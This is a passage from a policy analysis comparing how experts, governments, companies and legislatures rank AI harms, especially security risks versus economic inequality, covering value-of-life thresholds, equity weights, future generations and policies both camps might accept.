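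The unit's officials conceded in January, in the UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), that research did not yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. In June the unit became part of a new AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the technology department run jointly. The economist Simon Johnson chairs the institute, which is modelled on the AI Security Institute, according to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Its researchers will study productivity, jobs and growth, and whether the gains from AI reach all regions, income groups and generations.

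This is the closest Britain has come to an official body for AI-driven inequality. It began more than two years after the AI safety institute, and it supplies evidence while government departments decide policy. More than 20 companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised "close collaboration", but their joint statement does not commit them to share any particular data.

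### American institutions and the International AI Safety Report

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation, whereas Kyle had presented Britain's as a stronger defence against crime and foreign threats. But the two institutes' priorities are similar. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. It gave the centre no role in tracking jobs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead proposed a Department of Labor research hub on AI and the workforce.

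The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by more than 30 countries, covers a wider range of harms than either institute. It groups the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into eight categories. Four involve malicious use: crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The other four are unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The 2026 edition keeps a section on labour markets but drops the 2025 edition's separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research. The report describes the evidence for each risk but does not rank the risks.

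American states have different concerns. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from 18 state committees on AI, most published in 2024 or 2025. They sorted every risk the committees mentioned into the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories, then compared the results with the research documents the Repository is based on.

| Category | State committee reports | Research documents |
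| --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 50% | 51% |
| Inequality and job quality | 44% | 41% |
| Fraud and scams | 44% | 40% |
| Power centralization | 16% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

Inequality and job quality appeared in eight of the 18 state reports, and cyberattacks and weapons in three. (Migineishvili and colleagues elsewhere give 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, which doesn't match any whole number of reports out of 18.) This ranking is nearly the reverse of the Delphi panel's. A likely reason is that states run unemployment insurance and training programmes, while the federal government handles defence and intelligence. Wisconsin's task force, for example, was about the workforce from the start. The committees also wrote most of these reports before AI agents became good at hacking.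 In addition, the count gave a passing mention the same weight as a whole chapter.

Jobs have become a prominent topic in national politics, but this has not yet led to much policy on inequality. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied debates about AI and work in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. The US House of Representatives was among the chambers where speakers were most inclined to describe AI as an opportunity for workers. Senator Bernie Sanders was one exception in Congress, warning in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress imply a far smaller effect, with roughly 11 million fewer people in the labour force by 2050, although many people who lose a job find another.

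Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses in the November 2026 elections, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Chueri and Törnberg found that opposition parties talk more about AI's threats to work, and governing parties more about its opportunities. If that pattern holds, congressional Democrats should hold more hearings and give more speeches about lost jobs while a Republican is president. New benefits or taxes would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

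### What 200 large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Delphi team, allows a direct comparison between expert ratings and the AI risks that large companies recognise. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages in which a company recognised an AI risk, and human reviewers checked every result. The researchers also emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

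An acknowledgement is a company's public statement that an AI risk exists or is relevant, even if the company doesn't describe a response. Of the largest 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The table covers some of the 24 risks and shows how often companies acknowledged each one.

| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | In the Delphi panel's top five by severity? |
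| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | No |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | No |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Power concentration | 0% | 0.0% | Yes |

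To test whether companies gave more attention to more severe risks, Saeri and colleagues compared how 23 risks ranked on attention and on severity. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The result was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28.

The interval is wide because there are only 23 risks, so the true relationship could be weakly positive or moderately negative. The experts' top severity scores were also nearly equal, so chance differences in their order would hide part of any real relationship. The result still rules out a close match between the harms experts consider worst and the ones companies mention.

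Among the 100 largest companies, a company was about 7 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point of vulnerability to it on the experts' five-point scale. Even so, companies in sectors that experts considered "extremely vulnerable" to a risk failed to mention it 77% of the time.

The 3% for inequality and unemployment probably understates how often companies mention economic harm. The category for devaluation of human creativity includes AI that disrupts creative and knowledge-based industries, and 25% of the largest companies acknowledged it. Between 25% and 28% of these companies therefore acknowledged at least one of the two categories, not far below the 35% for weapons and cyberattacks. But some of the 25% may be publishers or studios worried about AI copying their products, which threatens their revenue more than it threatens anyone's wages.

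### Why silence does not prove neglect

Companies write annual reports mainly for investors, so the reports focus on threats to the company. A bank that loses money to an AI-assisted hacker has to explain the loss to its shareholders. If the same bank replaces its clerks with AI, the clerks lose their wages and the shareholders may gain. Even if it retrains the clerks generously, the bank may see no reason to list unemployment as a risk. Power concentration is even less likely to appear, because a dominant technology company has little to gain from calling its own dominance a danger, especially if competition authorities might read the report.

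The coding rules also exclude some relevant statements because a warning had to mention AI explicitly. They would miss a company's announcement of job cuts that referred only to "efficiency" or "restructuring". Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the largest 100 companies reported at least one measure against AI risks, while 68 acknowledged a specific risk. At least three companies therefore described precautions without naming a specific risk.

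The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company can mention cyberattacks in a standard paragraph and do nothing about them. The study measures what companies choose to disclose, which is often most of the information regulators and investors have.

It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded when the team drew the sample. Their safety frameworks cover several risks that other companies pass over. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100, which include Google and Meta, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. Google's safety framework covers loss of control in detail, so a company can discuss a risk at length in one document and say little about it in its annual report.

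Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a common core of AI risks, plus others that depend on their sector and role. They cite research that found British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after emissions reporting became compulsory. A similar rule for AI might change companies' behaviour, but only on the risks they have to report. Their example of a core risk is AI-enabled cyber threats, so employers might still not have to report how AI affects their workers' pay.

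### The claim that extreme risks distract from present harms

Many critics think talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. The best-known statement of this view is a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) names others who have made the claim, including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told *Scientific American* that vague ideas about extinction serve as "a smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

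These critics focus on different present harms. Gebru and others stress bias, privacy and misinformation. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, but the committee's near-term concerns included cyberattacks and terrorist content. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to prioritize speculative or present harms, and security harms can be either.

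Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction leaves less attention for present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, moves those debates towards future AI and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't yet exist. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries. They also doubt that attention is fixed, since alarm about one AI risk may lead people to take others more seriously.

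Later events have weakened the paper's evidence on legislation. Its authors noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk, and the Trump administration revoked the order. Neither change proves that talk of extinction distracted anyone, because the administration said it revoked the order for holding back innovation. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks.

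### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

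Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (including bias, misinformation and job losses) or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The next table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The figure in brackets is the adjusted P value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers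 usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, and the simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The other five differences are increases, though only one is significant. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

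This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants gave their ratings shortly after reading. Participants could also rate every harm highly, as in the AI Impacts survey, so they didn't have to prioritize one concern over another. Because Hoes and Gilardi grouped job losses with bias and misinformation, we can't tell from their results what happens to concern about inequality in particular.

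Campaigners may have a reason to talk about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported using nearer harms, such as disruption to employment, to raise concern about AI. News coverage does not seem to focus on extreme risks either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists AI system safety among the categories that get little coverage in American media. In the MIT taxonomy, that category includes AI pursuing its own goals.

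### Legislators' time and public money

Individual concern and institutional attention can differ, because parliaments have limited time and treasuries have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments therefore leave open whether extreme risks crowd out other subjects in political agendas, funding and regulation. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social and economic harms.

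In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected, the share about AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70% between 2023 and early 2026, and the share of those AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these figures imply that speeches on AI and work tripled from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, during the same years in which warnings about extinction became common. The study did not count speeches on extreme risks, so it can't show whether debate about jobs would have grown faster without them.

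Most of this attention was on topics other than inequality. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were investment in AI or support for adopting it, 21.8% were regulation or restriction, 20.6% were training, and only 2.3% were compensation, which included unemployment insurance, redistribution and basic income.

Recent events in Britain suggest that economic inequality and security harms from AI can gain attention at the same time. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham also admitted that four months earlier he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) reports that also on 30 November Liz Kendall, a former cabinet minister responsible for AI, wrote that AI's effect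 on jobs was "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern".

The British government's spending is less balanced. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an AI package in October 2026. Four security programmes received £415 million of the £621 million in itemised funding, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) reports that this includes £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The other £130 million is for cyber defence. The AI Economics Institute received £23 million, about an eighteenth of the security total.

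The ratio of 18 to 1 is a poor measure of how the government ranks the two kinds of harm. The sums may cover different numbers of years, and laboratories and cyber defences cost more than economists. A biosecurity laboratory would also help against natural epidemics. Much of what the government would spend on displaced workers, such as benefits and training, comes from other budgets. Most of the security money is for defending against attacks by people, which few critics would call a distraction.

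Ministers seem to want different kinds of evidence for economic and security harms from AI. In UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, wrote in November that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". Western added that the government was monitoring the labour market for changes it expected later and was already funding research and training. Nobody has yet carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with AI either, but the government is paying for defences before one happens.

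## Why the rankings disagree

Security harms rank above inequality in some of the exercises and below it in others, and several exercises leave inequality out.

| Exercise | Who judged | What they judged | Horizon | Unit of harm | Security harms | Inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | Probability of each level of severity | 5 years | Five levels, defined by deaths, dollars and other damage | In the top three twice, out of 24 | Outside the top five; power concentration 4th |
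| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,345 AI researchers | How much concern each scenario deserves | 30 years | None | 5th of 11 (engineered viruses) | 4th of 11 |
| University College London, 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | Their one greatest worry | None | None | Malicious use 1st (10.6%) | Jobs 4th (7.1%); inequality 3.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025–26 | Economists, AI experts, superforecasters | Probability or size of each outcome | To 2030 and 2050 | Deaths, dollars, jobs, wealth shares | Not ranked | Not ranked |
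| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Over 1,300 leaders and experts | Severity | 2 and 10 years | Score from 1 to 7 | Cyber insecurity 6th, then 8th | 7th both times, from any cause |
| British risk register, 2026 | Government departments | Likelihood and impact of a bad case | 2 years for attacks | Seven kinds of harm, combined | New cyberattacks score 3 out of 5 for impact | Not listed |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | The company | Which AI capabilities need safeguards | None | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracked | Not tracked |
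| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | The charity | Where more effort does most good | Very long | Good done per unit of effort | Engineered pandemics 3rd | No entry; power concentration 2nd |
| American state committees, mostly 2024–25 | 18 committees | Which risks to mention | None | None | In 16% of reports | In 44% of reports |

The rankings disagree partly because of differences in time horizon, question wording, and how harms are classified. Gradual harms have less time to build up over five years than over thirty, and a riot over lost jobs can be counted under inequality or conflict. Even people who agreed on all of this could disagree about how many dollars equal a death, whether it matters who loses the dollars, and how much weight to give rare disasters and people who don't exist yet.

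### How many dollars equal a death

American regulators compare deaths with money by using the value of a statistical life, which they base on what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death. That is the 2025 value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. At this rate, a million deaths are worth $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths on the Delphi scale.

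Other thresholds imply very different values. Dividing the money in each by the deaths gives these figures:

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| British risk register, top level | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
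| Metaculus forecasting question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute's question on AI-driven events | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest figure is 20,000 times the lowest. Nobody designed these thresholds to put a dollar value on lives, but they determine which harms qualify. The Delphi scale makes it unusually easy for a financial harm to count as catastrophic. Using the department's value would either raise the money threshold to $14.2 trillion or lower the death threshold to about 7,000. The first change would make it harder for lost wages to qualify, and the second would allow many more attacks to qualify. Either would probably have widened the lead of security harms over inequality, so the low dollar value per death can't explain why inequality ranked lower.

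One objection to pricing lives is that a single value treats a child and a 90-year-old alike, so some economists prefer to value years of life. Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) reports the economist Kip Viscusi's estimate of $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life, using a 3% interest rate. If every year counted the same, someone with ten years left would be worth about $5–7 million and someone with sixty years left about $17–22 million. An engineered virus that mainly killed old people would then rank lower than one that killed children.

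In 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission also proposed directly assigning children twice the value used for adults. Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Another objection is that values based on willingness to pay are lower for people who have less money. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that European estimates are about half as large as American ones, and that European income per person is also about half as large. If analysts applied this method worldwide, the same attack would count as less severe if it hit a poorer country. Most people would reject that conclusion, and analysts can avoid it by using one value for everyone.

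Refusing to price lives doesn't guarantee that they get more weight, though. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). If officials still count industry's costs in dollars, they may give unpriced health benefits too little weight.

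### Who loses the money

A sum of dollar losses ignores who loses them. If AI moves $10,000 a year from a clerk to a shareholder, the total loss is zero. Yet $10,000 probably matters much more to the clerk, and economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a person's welfare is the logarithm of their income. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) calls this choice "fairly standard" in empirical studies. For a clerk on $30,000 and a shareholder on $300,000, losing $10,000 reduces welfare by:

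- clerk: ln(30 ÷ 20) = 0.405
- shareholder: ln(300 ÷ 290) = 0.034

The clerk loses about 12 times as much welfare. If the $10,000 goes from the clerk to the shareholder, the shareholder gains only ln(310 ÷ 300) = 0.033, so total welfare falls by about 0.37 even though no money has disappeared.

Analysts can build this into a cost-benefit calculation with equity weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by a number that is higher for poorer people. A common formula is:

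weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

With η = 1, which matches logarithmic utility, and an average income of $60,000, a dollar lost by the clerk counts as $2 and a dollar lost by the shareholder as 20 cents. The British Treasury's appraisal guide, the Green Book, uses 1.3, which raises the weight on the clerk's dollar from 10 times the shareholder's to 20 times. For a call-centre worker on $5,000 a year, even η = 1 gives a weight of 12. Equity weights therefore matter most for AI's effects on poor countries, which most of the rankings barely measure.

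Many economists would rather leave out equity weights and let taxes and benefits deal with distribution, because weights can favour a wasteful policy that gives poor people a little money. That works only if governments compensate the people who lose. Equity weights also don't always favour economic harms over security harms. They give more weight to a fraud that empties a poor pensioner's account and less to lost pay among well-paid software engineers.

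None of this requires thinking that inequality is bad in itself. Someone who wants only the largest total of welfare will still care about the clerk, because money does more for the clerk than for the shareholder. Prioritarians go further. In the 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described their view as the belief that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, so the same improvement in welfare is more valuable for a miserable person than for a happy one.

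Much of the British public seems to agree. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people how valuable it was to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a 0 to 10 scale. If moving someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100, the median answer for moving someone from 9 to 10 was 49. This is roughly equivalent to measuring social welfare by adding up the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction.

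People who said the questions made no sense to them gave almost no extra weight to unhappy people, while those who understood the questions gave more than average. The method matters even more. Cooper and colleagues asked people to choose between gambles instead. By Layard and Oparina's calculation, if moving someone from 2 to 4 was worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2 and 12 in that study, compared with more than 50 in their own. A government could use either result to set weights, but Layard and Oparina rightly call the choice an ethical question that science can't answer.

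Egalitarians, unlike prioritarians, think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. The two views differ when the rich gain and nobody loses. In the economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress, the richest tenth's share of wealth rises to 80% by 2050, but the typical household also earns more than it would with slow progress. If nobody ended up poorer, this would be an improvement by both total welfare and the prioritarian measure. An egalitarian would think the added inequality was bad, though perhaps not bad enough to outweigh the gains.

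Parfit's "levelling down" objection is that egalitarians must then see something good in making the rich poorer, even when it helps nobody. Some egalitarians avoid this by caring instead about how people treat each other. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that the aim of equality is to end oppression, so that people can live as equals. On that view, the 80% wealth share is bad if it lets the owners of AI companies dominate politics or their workers, which makes inequality a similar concern to power concentration. Someone with this view could rank power concentration high and reduced wages fairly low, as 80,000 Hours does for other reasons.

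### Rare disasters and people who don't exist yet

A small probability of a huge disaster can outweigh a nearly certain economic change. The median expert at the Forecasting Research Institute thinks rapid AI progress would raise the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 from 1% to 5%. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the increase of four percentage points adds 32 million expected deaths, or about $450 trillion at the American value of a statistical life. The forecast shift of income from labour to capital in the United States would add up to very roughly $60 trillion between 2030 and 2050, even if every dollar shifted counted as a complete loss.

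If rapid progress added half a percentage point to the risk instead of four, the two figures would be about equal. They would also be closer if each death were assigned a lower dollar value because most of the victims would live in countries poorer than the United States. And the catastrophe could come from an accident instead of an attack, so only part of the $450 trillion counts as a security harm. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues found that experts' severity ratings diverged most over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. People who broadly agree about the likely course of events can therefore rank the two harms in opposite order.

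Extinction also raises the question of whether to count people who would never be born. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and another 800 billion will live later if humanity survives. The table compares a disaster that humanity recovers from, a possible extinction, and an economic harm that someone considers as bad as 6 million deaths.

| Harm | Counting only people alive now | Counting future people |
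| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% chance that 800 million die | 8 million | 8 million |
| Economic harm, lasting one generation | 6 million | 6 million |
| 0.05% chance of extinction | 4 million | 404 million |
| The same economic harm, repeated in each of 100 later generations | 6 million | 606 million |

Extinction moves from last place to far ahead of the first two harms when the ranking counts future people, but economic harm that never ends would overtake extinction. Concern for future generations therefore raises the ranking of any harm that people cannot reverse, which may include a permanent oligarchy as well as extinction. Anyone who ranks extinction first on these grounds must also believe that inequality would eventually recede.

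Critics question several steps in this reasoning. Some philosophers think that an action can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who are never born don't miss anything. Chevalier, citing the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad. Others accept that future people matter but don't want tiny probabilities to decide everything. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 800 billion people has an expected value of 800 lives saved, but few people would let 700 people die for that chance.

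Economists often discount future harms. At 3% a year, a harm in a hundred years counts about a nineteenth as much as the same harm today. Discounting makes sense for money because people can invest it, but it is harder to justify for suffering.

People can favour spending heavily on catastrophic risks without giving any weight to future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of output per head. Most of the scenarios Jones modelled justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion in the United States. The debate about future people therefore matters less than it seems for anyone who accepts a 1% risk and thinks money can reduce it.

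The weak point is that the value of a life comes from small, separate risks, such as those of a dangerous job. Chevalier tested it on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. The United States has spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence, on a generous estimate, and may have cut the chance of losing its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points:

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million per life

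That is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones. The public may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or people may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay. The last two explanations would mean governments spend too little on extinction risks, so the asteroid budget is weak evidence of what people value.

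### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of the AI debate is about values. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview show, then compared optimists with pessimists on each topic. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

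| Type of root disagreement | AI and jobs | Existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | 47.8% | 25.7% |
| Causes and effects | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Current facts | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Values | 6.7% | 11.1% |

The debate about jobs is largely about whether new work will appear as it did after earlier technologies. Some disagreements are also about values. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will spread and what society owes the people who lose out.

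These results probably understate how much values matter in the rankings. Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagree about one harm, whereas a ranking requires weighing one harm against another. Two podcast guests could agree on every forecast about wages and viruses and still disagree about which harm is worse, and this method would not detect that disagreement. Guests also often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements in their arguments.

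Familiarity with AI safety may also affect how experts rank the harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about a risk may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it.

The main disputes between the rankings differ in what could settle them:

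| Dispute | What would help settle it |
| --- | --- |
| Has AI lowered young people's employment or pay? | Payroll records linked to each employer's use of AI |
| How much damage has AI added to cybercrime? | Investigations of the tools attackers used, in a random sample of cases |
| Will displaced workers find equally good jobs? | Records that follow them for several years |
| How likely is an attack that kills millions? | Tests of models and records of near misses, but only in part |
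| How many dollars equal a death? | A value judgement; surveys can show what the public thinks |
| Should losses count more for poorer people? | A value judgement |
| Do people who are never born count? | A value judgement |

The first two are the most promising because they concern events that have already happened. Better evidence on them could change a five-year ranking but would do little to change one that depends on the risk of extinction.

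People also disagree about how much evidence they need before acting, which isn't quite a dispute about facts or values. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests researchers differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate and in which arguments they accept as evidence of a risk. It can be reasonable for the British government to apply different standards of evidence to biological attacks and job losses if an attack would be sudden and irreversible, but ministers should say that this is the reason.

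Some disputes are about definitions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against limiting the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, partly because researchers could then justify work on present systems only by showing that it reduces future catastrophes. Under the narrow definition, a study of wage losses would not count as AI safety research, even if the losses were very large.

### Policies both camps could accept

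Stix and Maas propose that people who can't settle such disputes should try to agree on policies instead. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries adopted without agreeing on why people have rights. Stix and Maas think this approach suits urgent problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

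One proposal lists four areas where researchers who focus on near-term harms could cooperate with those who focus on long-term ones: norms for publishing AI research that criminals could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that manipulate or control citizens. Someone worried about surveillance today and someone worried about a permanent dictatorship could both support the last of these. None of the four deals directly with wages or the distribution of AI's gains, so the proposal covers less of the dispute over economic and security harms than its framing might suggest.

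They also describe three drawbacks. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where the shared interest ends. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also produce only vague principles, such as a call for "responsible AI", that don't commit anyone to anything. They recommend tying agreements to specific actions.

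Such cooperation is rare in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and used a language model to score how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as bridging the two fields. Another 32 rejected the other field's approach outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. But many of the disengaged papers, such as studies of software bugs, had no reason to discuss the other field, so the 95.4% figure is weak evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found concerns common to both fields, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

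Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists policies that two teams with very different forecasts both support. One team thinks AI could surpass people at almost everything within about a decade, while the other expects gradual change like that brought by electricity. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they agree that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

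The two teams disagreed about the speed of progress, but both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. People who rank economic harm first could disagree with each other about that. A trade union, for example, might accept it only if employers shared the gains or gave workers time to retrain.

The economic and security camps could probably agree most easily on disclosure. If developers had to report how customers use their models, economists could see which jobs companies are automating, and security researchers could see which kinds of attack criminals attempt. Other policies reduce one harm but worsen the other. Allowing only a few licensed companies to run the most capable models could make attacks harder, but it could also leave those companies with most of the profits. The two camps might still agree to combine licensing with a tax on those profits, but they would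 have to negotiate both parts together.
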